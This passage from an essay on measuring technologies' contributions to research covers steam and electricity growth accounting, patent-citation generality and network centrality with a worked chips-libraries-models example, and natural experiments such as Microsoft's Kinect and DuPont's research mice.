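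Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, made this calculation for Britain over 150 years. The figures are percentage points of labour productivity growth per year:

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

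Steam contributed almost nothing in the first sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004) puts the peak of steam's contribution about a hundred years after Watt's invention. Early engines worked at low pressure and burned a lot of coal, and the annual cost of a horsepower was the same in 1830 as in 1800. In 1830 British industry still got as much power from water as from steam. High-pressure engines were far more economical, but they needed better boilers and became practical for textile mills only in the 1840s.

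The table also shows that a technology's estimated contribution depends on how broadly you define it. If "steam" includes railways, its contribution in 1850–70 is three times that of stationary engines alone.

Crafts says that growth accounting does not measure what would have been lost without a technology. A mill owner without a steam engine would have bought a water wheel or invested the money elsewhere, but growth accounting counts the engine's whole contribution as a gain from steam. Leunig concludes that growth accounting will always give a larger figure than the social saving. However, it shows when the gains arrived, which a social saving for a single year cannot.

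### Electric motors and redesigned factories

David, the critic of Fogel, found a similar lag with electricity in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which compared the slow gains from computers with those from the dynamo, an electric generator. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but an observer in 1900 would have seen little sign that electricity was making business more efficient, according to a summary by HNN, a history news site. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) found that steam still drove about 80 per cent of factory machinery around that time.

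Many owners who did install electric motors used them to turn sections of the old shafting, each driving a group of machines. This saved some energy but left the factory much as it was. The larger gains came only with a motor for each machine. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put up lighter, single-storey buildings with no overhead shafts, and alter one department without shutting down the rest. But few owners wanted to scrap factories that still worked.

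David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, date the productivity gains from electrification to the 1920s. Productivity in American manufacturing grew by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929, after about thirty years of growth below 1 per cent a year, and it sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. Firms had another reason to reorganise, because mass immigration from Europe had ended and industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher relative to prices than a decade earlier. David and Wright think electrification and the change in the labour market reinforced each other, so it would be wrong to credit the whole surge to electricity.

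In 1900, someone calculating the social saving of the electric motor would have treated it as a replacement for a steam engine, turning the same shafts in the same building. Judging an AI research tool only by how much time it saves on tasks researchers already do would be a similar mistake.

Still, a slow start is not evidence of later success. Historians study the dynamo because it succeeded, but plenty of disappointing technologies also started slowly. A better early sign is that some users are redesigning their work around the technology and doing much better than those who add it to their old methods. It also helps to know whether the obstacle holding the others back is temporary, as it was with the dynamo, because old factories wear out.

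### Whether someone else would have invented it

The alternative to a technology may also be the same technology, since another inventor might have produced it soon afterwards if the first had failed. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that several people made independently at about the same time. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that such cases suggest discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers are working on the problem.

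In most of the 148 cases, the inventors were less than ten years apart, according to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*. A ten-year delay would be short for most of the technologies in this history, but in AI, ten years covers the period from the first translation systems with attention to chatbots with hundreds of millions of users.

We can't use a list of inventions that several people made independently to estimate how common such inventions are, because the list leaves out everything that only one person invented. But others stop looking once an inventor publishes, so some inventions with a single inventor would otherwise have had a second one a year later. The similarity of the inventions also matters. (Roughly) Daily, a blog, gives the example of Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce, who both patented integrated circuits in 1959. Kilby's circuit needed fine wires attached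 by hand, while Noyce's had its connections laid down on the chip, which made it much easier to manufacture. Without Noyce, the world would still have had the idea of an integrated circuit, but perhaps not a practical way to mass-produce it so soon.

The evidence suggests that research without the Transformer would have faced a fairly short delay. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to a recurrent translation network, which reads one token at a time. In 2016 Ankur Parikh and colleagues at Google used attention without recurrence to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In May 2017, a month before the Transformer paper appeared, Jonas Gehring and colleagues at Facebook published a translation system that used attention and convolution, which combines neighbouring tokens. The system could process all the positions in a training passage at once,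 and it beat Google's recurrent system on standard tests.

So a good alternative for translation already existed, and it could be trained in parallel. The field still lacked a design that relied on attention without recurrence or convolution, and this design kept improving as laboratories made it larger. Researchers routinely remove parts of a network to see whether they are needed, and several groups were already close, so a reasonable guess is that the design would have arrived one or two years later. The delay could have been longer if convolution had worked well enough that nobody felt the need to drop it.

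Without the Transformer, language research would probably have taken a similar direction at first. Early in 2018 two teams published systems, ELMo and ULMFiT, that trained an LSTM on a large body of text and then adapted it to particular tasks. Later that year, OpenAI's first GPT model and Google's BERT applied the same general idea to Transformers. The idea did not depend on the Transformer, though the Transformer made scaling it up much more worthwhile.

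Later rivals to the Transformer are harder to interpret as evidence of how long a substitute would have taken. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in December 2023, carries a memory of fixed size forward, as an LSTM does, but can train in parallel. At up to about 3 billion parameters, it matched Transformers twice its size. The six and a half years between the Transformer and Mamba overstate the delay, because few people were looking for a substitute while the Transformer worked so well. But Mamba's designers could draw on years of experience with training Transformers, and without it a substitute might have taken longer. Many newer designs combine Mamba-like layers with some attention, since a fixed memory is poor at recalling exact details from a long text, so attention looks harder to replace than the Transformer as a whole.

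### Delays and lasting losses

If another team had published an equivalent design in 2019, researchers would have worked with poorer tools for two years and then largely caught up. If the best substitute had always needed more computing power, the loss would have been permanent, although in a fast-growing field it might not have looked large. Suppose the computing power that a laboratory can afford doubles every year. If its methods need twice as much computing power as the missing technology would have, it reaches every result a year late. In general,

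$$\text{delay in years}=\frac{\log_2(\text{handicap})}{\text{doublings per year}}$$

where the handicap is how many times more computing power, or money, the substitute needs. In the graphics-chip example the handicap is 4. If the cost of using the next-best machine halves every two years, it makes half a doubling of progress a year, so it can do the $10 million workload for $10 million after four years. Graphics chips would have become cheaper in the meantime too, so a laboratory without them would stay four years behind for as long as the ratio held.

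The delay from not having a technology grows if the handicap of working without it grows. The Transformer's measured advantage over the LSTM increases with training compute, so a field that had stuck with LSTMs would have fallen further behind as its models grew. But researchers would also have had a stronger reason to look for something better.

Even a short delay can have lasting effects if people commit to another approach in the meantime, as British cotton mills did with the mule. If the Transformer had been published in 2019 instead of 2017, convolutional language models might have had two more years of success and attracted their own specialised software and chips. The Transformer would then have had to compete with a design that existing tools already supported better.

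## Tracing influence through patents, papers and citation networks

Citations are an easier way to compare thousands of inventions at once than careful counterfactuals, which nobody can work out for every technology in a field. A patent cites the earlier patents it builds on, and a paper cites the earlier work it draws on, so these citations form a rough record of which ideas influenced which others.

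### The generality index

The generality index is a score from 0 to 1 for how widely an invention's later citations spread across fields:

$$G=1-\sum_j s_j^2$$

Here *s*_j is the share of the citations that come from field *j*. Suppose 50 per cent of the citations to a patent come from chemistry, 30 per cent from medicine and 20 per cent from electronics. The squares of these shares, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, add up to 0.38, so *G* is 0.62. If 90 per cent came from chemistry and 10 per cent from medicine, *G* would be only 0.18. *G* is also the chance that, if you pick a citation at random, put it back and pick again, the two come from different fields.

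The measure became popular partly because *The NBER Patent Citation Data File* (Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg, 2001) included it with a large database of American patents that other researchers could use. It has two technical problems that matter in practice.

One problem is that an invention with few citations cannot score highly. With two citations, it can score at most 0.5, even if they come from different fields. The usual correction is to multiply *G* by *N*/(*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of citations. With ten citations, the first patent's score rises from 0.62 to 0.69. The correction removes the bias on average, but a patent with two citations from different fields now scores 1 on almost no evidence. It is therefore safer to leave out inventions with very few citations.

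The other problem is that the score depends on how fields are divided into classes. The American patent system splits one large area of chemistry into many classes, while some parts of physics have a single class. A patent with citations spread evenly over ten of those chemical classes would score 0.9, but it would score 0 if the classes were merged. The same could easily happen in AI, where machine learning, neural networks and computer vision are separate subject labels on papers that often have the same authors.

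### Searching patents for general-purpose technologies

Hall and Trajtenberg (2004) did the best-known search of this kind in *Uncovering GPTs with Patent Data*, where "GPT" stands for general-purpose technology. They began with about three million American patents from 1967 to 1999 and kept the 780 most cited. These patents are very unusual, since almost half of all patents receive at most one citation.

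Hall and Trajtenberg expected a general-purpose technology to show four signs in patent data. Patents in many other fields would cite it, and so would many patents in its own field. Invention would surge in the fields citing it. Citations might also arrive later than average, because such technologies take a long time to spread.

Each of these measures, used alone, picked out different technologies. The patents with the highest generality were mostly in chemicals. Long delays picked out older, slow-moving technologies such as packaging, and fast growth picked out computing. So Hall and Trajtenberg looked for patents that ranked in the top fifth of the 780 on all three of these measures: their own generality, the generality of the patents citing them, and the growth of their patent class over the next five years. They repeated the search using five ways of classifying technologies and industries.

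Twenty patents passed at least once, and 18 of them were in information and communication technology. Of those, seven covered object-oriented and window-based software, four internet commerce and communication, three audio and video, two handheld computers, one telecommunications, and one chip manufacturing. The other two covered a process used in papermaking and sewage treatment, and absorbable surgical stitches.

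This is a believable list for the 1980s and 1990s, and Hall and Trajtenberg called the exercise a qualified success. But the third measure requires fast growth, which made it likely that the list would be mostly computing. They had already found that computing classes dominated the fastest-growing part of the patent system in every period they examined. Some of that growth also had little to do with technology, because from the mid-1980s chip companies built up patents to deter lawsuits and bargain over licences.

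It would be wrong to treat these inventions as the source of the technology, as one patent on the list shows. Its inventor applied for it in 1983, probably without internet commerce in mind, and a later owner enforced it against companies such as Microsoft and Apple. Hall and Trajtenberg suggest that citations to patents like this are symptoms of a general-purpose technology's spread through the economy.

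Moser and Nicholas (2004), in *Was electricity a general purpose technology*, applied similar measures to these to patents that publicly traded companies held in the 1920s. They rejected the hypothesis that electricity was a general-purpose technology, although it should have been an easy case.

Petralia (2017), in *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT*, points to a likely reason. Computerised patent records began in 1975, so researchers studying older inventions had to work backwards from the citations in modern patents. This method assumes that the links survive for decades. An engineer designing a washing machine in 1980 depended on the electric motors of the 1920s, but would have cited a recent motor patent, if they cited one at all.

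Petralia instead used patent documents from the period. Electrical and electronic inventions grew from about 1 per cent of American patents in 1850 to almost 10 per cent in 1930, and electricity qualified on Petralia's measures. Petralia's later paper, *Mapping General Purpose Technologies with Patent Data*, developed this into a three-part indicator. It uses patent growth to measure a technology's scope for improvement and a text search to measure the range of products and processes that use it. The third part measures how well the technology complements others.

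A separate reply, *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (2007), argued that patent statistics were the wrong tool for studying productivity. It tested whether electrification and energy productivity moved together over the long run in Swedish industry and found a clear effect in the broad branches that used electricity for several purposes.

Electric motors changed factory design so much that when electricity fails the citation measures, the measures are probably at fault. But if researchers keep adjusting a measure until electricity passes, that result is no longer evidence that the measure works. They also need to show that unremarkable technologies fail it.

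Passing the test also doesn't distinguish between the two economic concepts, general-purpose technology and method of invention. Petralia mentions a study by Feldman and Yoon that found the Cohen–Boyer technique for recombining genetic material had the characteristics of a general-purpose technology. It is also a good example of a method of invention, since biologists use it to make new organisms and drugs.

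### From single inventions to networks

The generality index counts only direct citations. If chip research mostly helps people write software libraries, and the libraries help people build AI models, chips will look narrow even though both the libraries and the models depend on them. Network centrality solves this by adding up the effects at every step.

The first step is to measure how much each field draws on the others. *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation* (Chen, Liu and Ma, 2025) gives a simple example in which food patents make 100 citations: 40 to other food patents, 50 to electronics and 10 to medical devices. Each field's share of these citations is used as its share of the knowledge that food draws on. Economists call electronics "upstream" of food because knowledge flows from electronics to food.

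Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016), in *Innovation Network*, tested whether such a map could predict later patenting. They used 1.8 million American patents and drew the map from citations made between 1975 and 1984. They then combined it with the growth of patenting in each field's upstream fields to predict how much that field would patent after 1995. Fields with more upstream invention to build on later patented more. Fixing the map in advance mattered because a later boom in two fields could otherwise have created the citations between them.

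A prediction like this can still succeed for the wrong reason. If demand for consumer electronics rises, chipmakers and software companies may both patent more, even if neither learns from the other. In *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, Liu and Ma (2021) extended the test to patents from around the world and used changes in tax rules that made research cheaper in some fields than in others. A field's patenting responded to earlier invention in upstream fields but not in downstream ones. Shared demand can't easily explain this, because it should work in both directions.

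They also found that citation patterns only weakly resemble the patterns of which industries buy from which. So a laboratory's spending on chips is weak evidence of how much its researchers learn from chip design. Both the purchases and the learning can shape research, but patent citations cover only the learning.

### How much research central fields should get

Liu and Ma then asked how a society should divide its researchers among fields if it cared about later effects as well as immediate ones. In the version by Chen and colleagues, the answer is:

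$$\gamma'\propto\beta'\left(I-\frac{\Omega}{1+\rho/\lambda}\right)^{-1}=\beta'\left(I+\frac{\Omega}{1+\rho/\lambda}+\left(\frac{\Omega}{1+\rho/\lambda}\right)^2+\cdots\right)$$

γ (gamma) lists each field's best share of research effort, and β (beta) lists each field's share of what consumers want. The table Ω (omega) contains the citation shares. ρ (rho) is the rate at which society discounts the future, and λ (lambda) is how quickly new research adds to a field's knowledge. *I* is the identity matrix, and multiplying β by it leaves β unchanged.

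The first term of the sum on the right is how much consumers gain directly from better products in each field. The second is the help each field gives to fields one step downstream, the third is the help it gives to fields two steps downstream, and so on. Each step counts for less than the one before because its benefits arrive later. Chen and colleagues assume that ρ is 0.05 and λ is 0.17, so each step counts for about 77 per cent as much as the last.

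In their example, consumers spend 40 per cent of their money on food, 40 per cent on electronics and 20 per cent on medical devices. The best division of research is 18 per cent for food, 69 per cent for electronics and 13 per cent for medical devices. Electronics gets far more than its share of spending because the other two fields draw heavily on it. An extremely impatient society would divide research in proportion to spending. An extremely patient one would choose the division that gave the fastest long-run growth, which here means putting 81 per cent into electronics.

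### A worked example with chips, libraries and models

The same calculation can be done by hand for three AI technologies. Give each technology *i* a weight

$$v_i=b_i+d\sum_j W_{ij}\,v_j$$

where *b*_i is its direct value, *W*_ij is the share of technology *j*'s knowledge that comes from technology *i*, and *d* is the weight on later effects. It does the same job as 1/(1 + ρ/λ) in the formula above. Suppose people want only AI models for their own sake, so models have a direct value of 1, and chips and libraries have none. The shares below are invented for illustration:

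| Source of knowledge | Used in chips | Used in libraries | Used in models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| Libraries | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Models | 0% | 0% | 25% |

Models are the place to start, because they feed only into later models. With *d* = 0.9, their weight is 1 + 0.9 × 0.25 × *v*_models, which gives 1.29. Libraries feed into libraries and models, so their weight is 0.9 × (0.5 × *v*_libraries + 0.5 × 1.29), or 1.06. For chips it is 0.9 × (*v*_chips + 0.5 × 1.06 + 0.25 × 1.29), or 7.65. Repeating this with other values of *d* gives:

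| Weight on later effects (*d*) | Chips | Libraries | Models | Chips' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 1.14 | 24% |
| 0.77 | 2.38 | 0.78 | 1.24 | 54% |
| 0.9 | 7.65 | 1.06 | 1.29 | 77% |

The middle row uses the values of ρ and λ that Chen and colleagues assume. Models come first when *d* is 0.5, the two are equal when it is two thirds, and chips come first by a wide margin when it is 0.9. Citation data can't settle which value of *d* is right, because that depends on how much the person making the judgement cares about effects several steps away. So two people could agree on every number in the first table and still disagree about which technology matters most.

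The large weight for chips also depends on the assumption that chip designers learn only from other chip designers. If AI systems supplied a fifth of the knowledge behind new chips, and *d* stayed at 0.9, the weight of chips would fall to 5.38, while libraries would rise to 2.08 and models to 2.54. A fairly small flow of knowledge back to chips would therefore double the weight of models. Links like this one are worth checking first when using such a network for AI, because they can change quickly and old citations won't show the change.

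To study direction, you can run the calculation once for each competing approach, as with the earlier methods. Suppose programs of hand-written rules draw 10 per cent of their knowledge from chips and 90 per cent from earlier programs of the same kind. With *d* = 0.5, chips have a weight of 0.18 if people value only these programs and 0.48 if they value only neural models, so chips matter 2.6 times as much to the neural approach. With *d* = 0.9, the weights are 4.74 and 7.65, a ratio of only 1.6. A high *d* gives more weight to distant steps, and over enough steps almost everything traces back to chips. A low *d* is therefore more useful for questions about direction, because it preserves the differences between approaches.

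### What the estimates for real economies are worth

In the patent data, medical science, semiconductors and computing are among the most central fields. Chen and colleagues calculate that the United States underfunds semiconductor research by about 21 per cent, or roughly $10 billion a year. In their model, such gaps arise because companies choose research for the profit it brings them, and they earn little when people in other fields later learn from it.

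Liu and Ma also estimate how much richer a country would be with the best division of research. If *r* is the actual division, the gain *L* is given by

$$\ln L=\frac{\psi\lambda}{\rho}\;\gamma'(\ln\gamma-\ln r)$$

where ψ (psi) is how strongly knowledge raises productivity. The last part of the formula is a measure of how far the actual division is from the best one. In the example with food, electronics and medical devices, splitting research equally would cost consumers about 5.4 per cent of their consumption, using a ψ of 0.06.

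The estimated gain for the United States has changed a lot between drafts. In 2021 Liu and Ma put it at more than 19.6 per cent just from matching Japan's efficiency. Their June 2024 draft put it at 8 per cent for moving to the best division of R&D, with 5.6 per cent for both Japan and China. The conference version, *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation* (2025), also gives 8 per cent for the United States.

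Even that figure may be too high. Chen and colleagues' parameters make ψλ/ρ equal to 0.204, and their chart of misallocation scores for economies goes up to only about 0.15. Multiplying the two gives a gain of about 3 per cent at most. The ranking of fields is probably more reliable than the size of the gain, since ψ affects the gain but not the ranking.

A country that learns a lot from abroad has less reason to fund central fields itself. About 70 per cent of citations in American patents are to other American patents, but the domestic share is well below half in China, South Korea and Germany. The same reasoning should apply to laboratories. A small laboratory that can freely use other people's software libraries may do best to spend its time on models, even if the field would gain more from better libraries.

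### Job advertisements, papers and shared vocabulary

Patents are a poor source for recent AI research, much of which appears first in papers or software. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2021), in *Could machine learning be a general purpose technology*, used online job advertisements instead. They wanted a test that managers could apply before a technology had spread widely. They compared several emerging technologies by how many industries were hiring for them, and by how important and varied the research jobs were. Machine learning and related data-science techniques looked more likely than the others to be general-purpose technologies.

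Looking at research jobs is a good idea, because a company that hires researchers in a technology is probably trying to invent something with it. It also partly answers the objection that few businesses were using AI at the time, since a technology can appear in a small share of job advertisements but in a wide range of industries. But advertisements record what employers hope to do, and some employers list fashionable skills that the job doesn't need. Advertisements also miss tools that need no specialist. For example, a biologist can run a program on a graphics chip without the laboratory hiring a chip specialist.

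Papers give more direct evidence about research itself. Klinger and colleagues identified about 15,000 deep learning papers from their abstracts, using a program that groups words that tend to occur together. They then tested deep learning's growth, spread and influence. They found that its share of the papers they studied rose from 3 per cent before 2012 to 15 per cent afterwards. The share rose in virtually every computer science subject, most of all in computer vision and in subjects that develop learning methods. In most subjects, deep learning also made up a larger share of the most-cited quarter of papers than of all papers.

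The first two tests are good evidence of a change in direction because they measure shares of research rather than totals. The third is weaker because, as Klinger and colleagues acknowledge, citations may show only that a subject is attracting attention.

All of these counts depend on the definition of AI. *AI Technological Trajectories in Patent Data* compared four definitions, which covered between 3 and 17 per cent of all American patents. Only 1.36 per cent of patents met all four. The smallest group, found by searching for recent AI keywords, had the strongest signs of a general-purpose technology. This may be partly because today's keywords name techniques that succeeded, so the search leaves out the failures.

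Citation evidence can also mislead when it lacks a comparison group. PPC Land's *Generative AI shows characteristics of general purpose technology* describes an analysis of generative AI patents from 2010 to 2020. More than 80 per cent of them received citations within three years, and the citations came from more technology fields than the original patents covered. But a patent usually belongs to a few fields and can receive citations from any number, so many ordinary patents might show the same pattern. The analysis would be more convincing if it compared the generative AI patents with other patents of the same age and with the same number of citations.

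In their newest work, Chen and colleagues compare the wording of 246 million academic articles and 64 million patents from 1902 to 2021, without using citations. If words that electronics used five years ago now appear in medicine, they treat electronics as upstream of medicine. They use a regression to find the mix of all fields' earlier vocabularies that best reproduces each field's current one. The resulting network is similar to the citation network where both exist. It also connects science to technology, and scientific fields are more central in it than patent classes.

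Shared words can also mislead. When Klinger and colleagues matched research subjects to industries by their wording, their program strongly linked game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) to the gaming business.

### Where citation measures go wrong

Citations take years to accumulate. Hall and Trajtenberg estimate that a typical patent gets just over half of its citations within six years of the application. A 1976 Siemens patent on computer architecture received essentially no citations until after it expired in 1994, and then received more than 200. In AI, researchers cited the original LSTM paper far more in the 2010s than in its first decade, so a ranking by citations made in 2005 would have placed it much too low.

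Delays can also create false trends. Average generality in the American patent data falls steeply for patents from the mid-1990s, but only because the newest patents had little time to collect citations. Comparing inventions of the same age over the same number of years is fairer, though it can't show which of this year's papers will matter in ten years.

Some tools are so basic that people stop citing them. Chen and colleagues note that this happens to classic ideas and sometimes to whole fields that supply methods. Hardly anyone who trains a neural network cites the inventors of the chain rule or the engineers who designed the chip. The most successful enabling technologies are especially likely to go uncited, so citations understate the influence of the technologies this kind of study is looking for.

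Public code partly solves this problem, because a program that uses PyTorch has to import it by name. Counting these imports across projects gives a much fuller picture of which libraries researchers use. Searching the text of papers for the names of chips and datasets can do the same for hardware and data, if authors mention them.

Methods that stay inside a laboratory leave no trace in patents, papers or citations. Klinger and colleagues could rely on preprints in 2018 because AI companies published a great deal of their work, partly to attract researchers. By 2023 this had begun to change, and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute or training method. Companies have most reason to hide the methods that give them the biggest advantage, so the missing methods are unlikely to be a random sample. A citation network of recent AI research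 will therefore give too much weight to open tools and too little to private ones. Job advertisements may help a little, because a company that keeps a technique secret still has to hire people who can work on it.

Finally, people often cite work they didn't depend on. In the United States, the patent examiner makes the final decision on which earlier patents to cite, and can add some the inventor had never seen. Researchers cite rival methods to show that their own is better. The Transformer paper cites the recurrent and convolutional translation systems it outperformed, and a simple count would record those citations as influence, just like its citations of earlier work on attention.

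Even a citation that records real use doesn't show that the user had no alternative. It is closer to the tonnage on one of Fogel's railroad lines than to his social saving, the extra cost of moving the same goods without railroads. In the late 2010s, many AI researchers moved from Google's TensorFlow library to PyTorch, which did much the same job. Both libraries would have a large weight in a citation network, although researchers could have managed with either. To find out how much researchers needed a tool, we have to see what they did without it, for example by comparing those who gained access with others doing similar work who did not.

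## Natural experiments on new research tools

The first researchers to get a new tool tend to have money, good contacts and a taste for new methods, and they would probably have published more than their colleagues even without it. Simply comparing users with non-users will therefore probably overstate the tool's effect.

Scientists compete for time at large facilities such as particle accelerators and X-ray sources, which tend to favour applicants with strong reputations. This bias is hard to remove, even with a lot of data. To allow for it, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific tools and Innovation*, compared 310,086 papers based on work at 88 facilities with about three million other papers by the same last-named authors, who usually lead the research. They counted a paper as novel if it cited unusual combinations of journals. After adjusting for team size and other differences,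 they found that facility papers had a 37.9 per cent chance of being novel, compared with 36.4 per cent for the others.

Comparing authors with themselves removes lasting differences between people, which made the estimated link about a fifth weaker, but it can't remove differences between projects. A scientist may save her most unusual idea for the accelerator, and the reviewers may choose it for that reason. The gap was wider in the health sciences, at 62.3 against 57.7 per cent. Zhang and colleagues think this is because fields outside physics gain more from using its machines, but the wider gap could equally mean that only unusual medical projects need an accelerator.

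A study like this can describe how facility papers differ from others. If the facilities select novel projects, it also suggests that their own effect on novelty is less than 1.5 percentage points on average. A government can't use it to estimate how much another accelerator would increase novelty. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they found a correlation, and suggest comparing successful applicants with unsuccessful ones. The fairest comparison would be between applicants who only just succeeded and those who only just failed, since reviewers thought their proposals were about equally good.

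### Comparing changes instead of levels

A natural experiment is an event outside the researchers' control that gives a tool to some of them and not to others. Difference-in-differences compares the change in the group that got the tool with the change in a similar group that did not:

$$\text{effect}=(T_{\text{after}}-T_{\text{before}})-(C_{\text{after}}-C_{\text{before}})$$

*T* is the average outcome, such as papers per year, for the group that got the tool, and *C* is the average for the comparison group, or controls. Measuring each group's change removes any lasting difference between the groups, and subtracting the controls' change also removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as growth in the number of journals.

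The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool, an assumption economists call parallel trends. They can check whether the groups moved together before the tool arrived, but nobody can observe what would have happened afterwards without it. The assumption is more plausible when the tool arrives unexpectedly. If researchers see a tool coming, they may delay projects until they have it. If a company builds a tool because a field is booming, the boom will look like an effect of the tool.

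### Microsoft's Kinect

Microsoft launched the Kinect on 4 November 2010 as a $150 add-on for its Xbox games console. It tracked players' movements in three dimensions so that they could control games with their bodies. Researchers who wanted to track movement this way had previously written their own software to interpret camera images, and the best available depth cameras cost $10,000 to $20,000.

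On the day the Kinect launched, Adafruit, an electronics company, offered $1,000 for software to connect it to other devices. Adafruit doubled the prize after Microsoft said it would work with law enforcement to prevent tampering. A week later Héctor Martín, a Spanish student who didn't own an Xbox, won the prize with a Kinect he had bought that morning. Microsoft soon dropped its objections, and researchers had a cheap motion sensor, though neither they nor Microsoft had planned for it.

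Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, used this accident to measure how the tool affected research. They compared papers from 2007–10 with papers from 2011–14, using a large database of computer science and electrical engineering publications. Their sample had 12,549 insiders, who had published on motion sensing before the launch, and 9,590 outsiders, who first did so afterwards. Another 160,845 researchers never published on it.

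They drew the controls from this last group, choosing people whose records before the launch were similar in output, number of co-authors and spread of subjects. For the outsiders, they also matched people on how closely their co-authors connected them to insiders. They dropped researchers without a good match, so the comparison covers fewer people than the full sample. The average number of papers per researcher per year was:

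| Group | 2007–10 | 2011–14 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 1.18 | 1.25 | +0.07 |
| Controls for insiders | 1.21 | 1.15 | −0.06 |
| Outsiders | 1.07 | 1.68 | +0.61 |
| Controls for outsiders | 1.09 | 1.02 | −0.07 |

For outsiders, the difference-in-differences is 0.61 − (−0.07), or 0.68 papers a year. To get a percentage, divide the outsiders' growth by the controls' growth:

$$\frac{1.68/1.07}{1.02/1.09}\approx 1.68$$

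Outsiders' output therefore rose by 68 per cent relative to their controls. Furman and Teodoridis's regression, which also adjusts for career length, gives 65 per cent, or about two extra papers for every three, although they write three for every two. For insiders, the raw averages give 11 per cent and the regression 9 per cent. Weighting papers by citations gives similar results, so the extra papers do not seem to have been of lower quality.

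After the Kinect came out, researchers who already worked on motion sensing published slightly more and moved into new subjects, even though the device might have hurt them by doing work that had taken them years to learn. Those who had specialised most in motion sensing broadened the most. One later adapted computer vision methods for diagnosing malaria.

The Kinect was also far cheaper than earlier depth cameras and heavily publicized, so not all of its effect came from automation. Furman and Teodoridis think price mattered less, because the universities and companies that gained the most highly cited papers included both rich and poorer ones. How much of the effect came from price hardly matters when judging what research would have lost without the Kinect, because researchers would have lost the low price too.

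### Did the Kinect change the direction of research?

Furman and Teodoridis used a program to sort the papers into about 50 topics by the words in their abstracts. The number of topics each researcher covered in a year rose by 8 per cent for insiders and 65 per cent for outsiders, relative to controls. This measure counts a topic again for every paper that touches on it, so it rises when people publish more, even if their research doesn't change direction. The study's averages imply that the number of topics per paper rose by about 14 per cent among both outsiders and their controls.

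When each topic is counted only once a year, the outsiders' increase is 43 per cent. They covered more topics, but people who write more papers usually do.

The figures on newcomers are better evidence about direction, because they are shares of all new authors. Among authors who first appeared in the database in 2010, 0.99 per cent had a paper on motion sensing. That share had been about the same for three years, then rose every year to 2.50 per cent in 2014. This comparison has no control group, so other advances in computer vision may have contributed to the rise, but the timing fits the Kinect well.

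### Selection among the outsiders

The result for outsiders has a more serious problem. Insiders belonged to their group before the Kinect came out, but outsiders got into theirs by publishing on motion sensing after 2010. Someone who publishes more papers is more likely to have at least one on motion sensing, so the outsider group will contain too many people whose output was going to rise anyway.

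An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a group of researchers have identical records up to 2010, and the Kinect has no effect on how much they publish. Over the next four years, half of them publish one paper each and half publish seven, so the average is four, close to the real controls' average. Every paper has the same small chance of being about motion sensing, so the more productive half are seven times as likely to write such a paper and make up seven eighths of the outsiders. Outsiders then average 6.25 papers and everyone else about 4, so the Kinect appears to raise output by 56 per cent.

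Furman and Teodoridis's best answer to this is that outsiders also published 36 per cent more on subjects other than motion sensing. The whole increase therefore can't consist of the motion-sensing papers that put people in the group. But in the invented example, outsiders still average 5.25 papers, 31 per cent more than everyone else, after we remove one motion-sensing paper from each outsider's total.

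The other checks don't settle the matter either. Outsiders and controls had similar trends before 2010 and diverged immediately afterwards, but the matching made the earlier trends similar, and selection on later papers would also produce a sudden gap. Matching can only use what people had done before the launch, so it can't identify who was about to get a grant or hire three students.

The Kinect may still have affected outsiders, but 65 per cent is probably too high, and the 9 per cent for insiders is a more reliable estimate. The bias may be smaller than in the example, because later output among people with matching records may vary less than one paper against seven. A better test for outsiders would define the group by its work before 2010. For instance, it could compare all roboticists who had never worked on motion sensing by then, whether or not they later took up the Kinect, with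 engineers in fields that had no use for motion sensing.

### Research mice and cell collections

Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, avoided this problem by following tools instead of people. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering laboratory mice. Onco mice are prone to cancer, while Cre-lox mice have a gene that scientists can switch on or off in a particular tissue. Academics had to buy costly licences and report to DuPont every year. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), agreements with the US National Institutes of Health in 1998 and 1999 replaced these requirements with a one-page form and a small fee. In an earlier draft of their paper, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) say that mouse geneticists had not anticipated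 the timing or scope of the agreements.

The team counted citations to 2,171 papers that each introduced a type of mouse. Of these, 130 described Onco or Cre-lox mice. The rest described mice that the agreements didn't affect, mostly "knock-out" mice, in which scientists have disabled a gene. Biologists normally cite the original paper when they use one of these mice, so citations are a better record of use here than in most fields.

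Philippe Aghion gives the main results in his lecture slides, *Économie de la science* (Aghion, 2016). After the agreements, annual citations to the papers on Onco and Cre-lox mice rose by 30 per cent relative to the others:

| Citations from | Change relative to controls |
|---|---|
| Lead researchers who had not cited the paper before | +38% |
| Lead researchers who had | +14% (not significant) |
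| Papers with new keywords | +26% |
| Papers with old keywords | −8% (not significant) |

As with the Kinect, newcomers seem to have gained most. Here, though, nobody could enter the treated group by becoming more productive. The new keywords also suggest that research changed direction. The effect grew over time. When the team allowed for different trends in the two groups, citations rose by about 15 per cent at first and then by a further 5 per cent a year.

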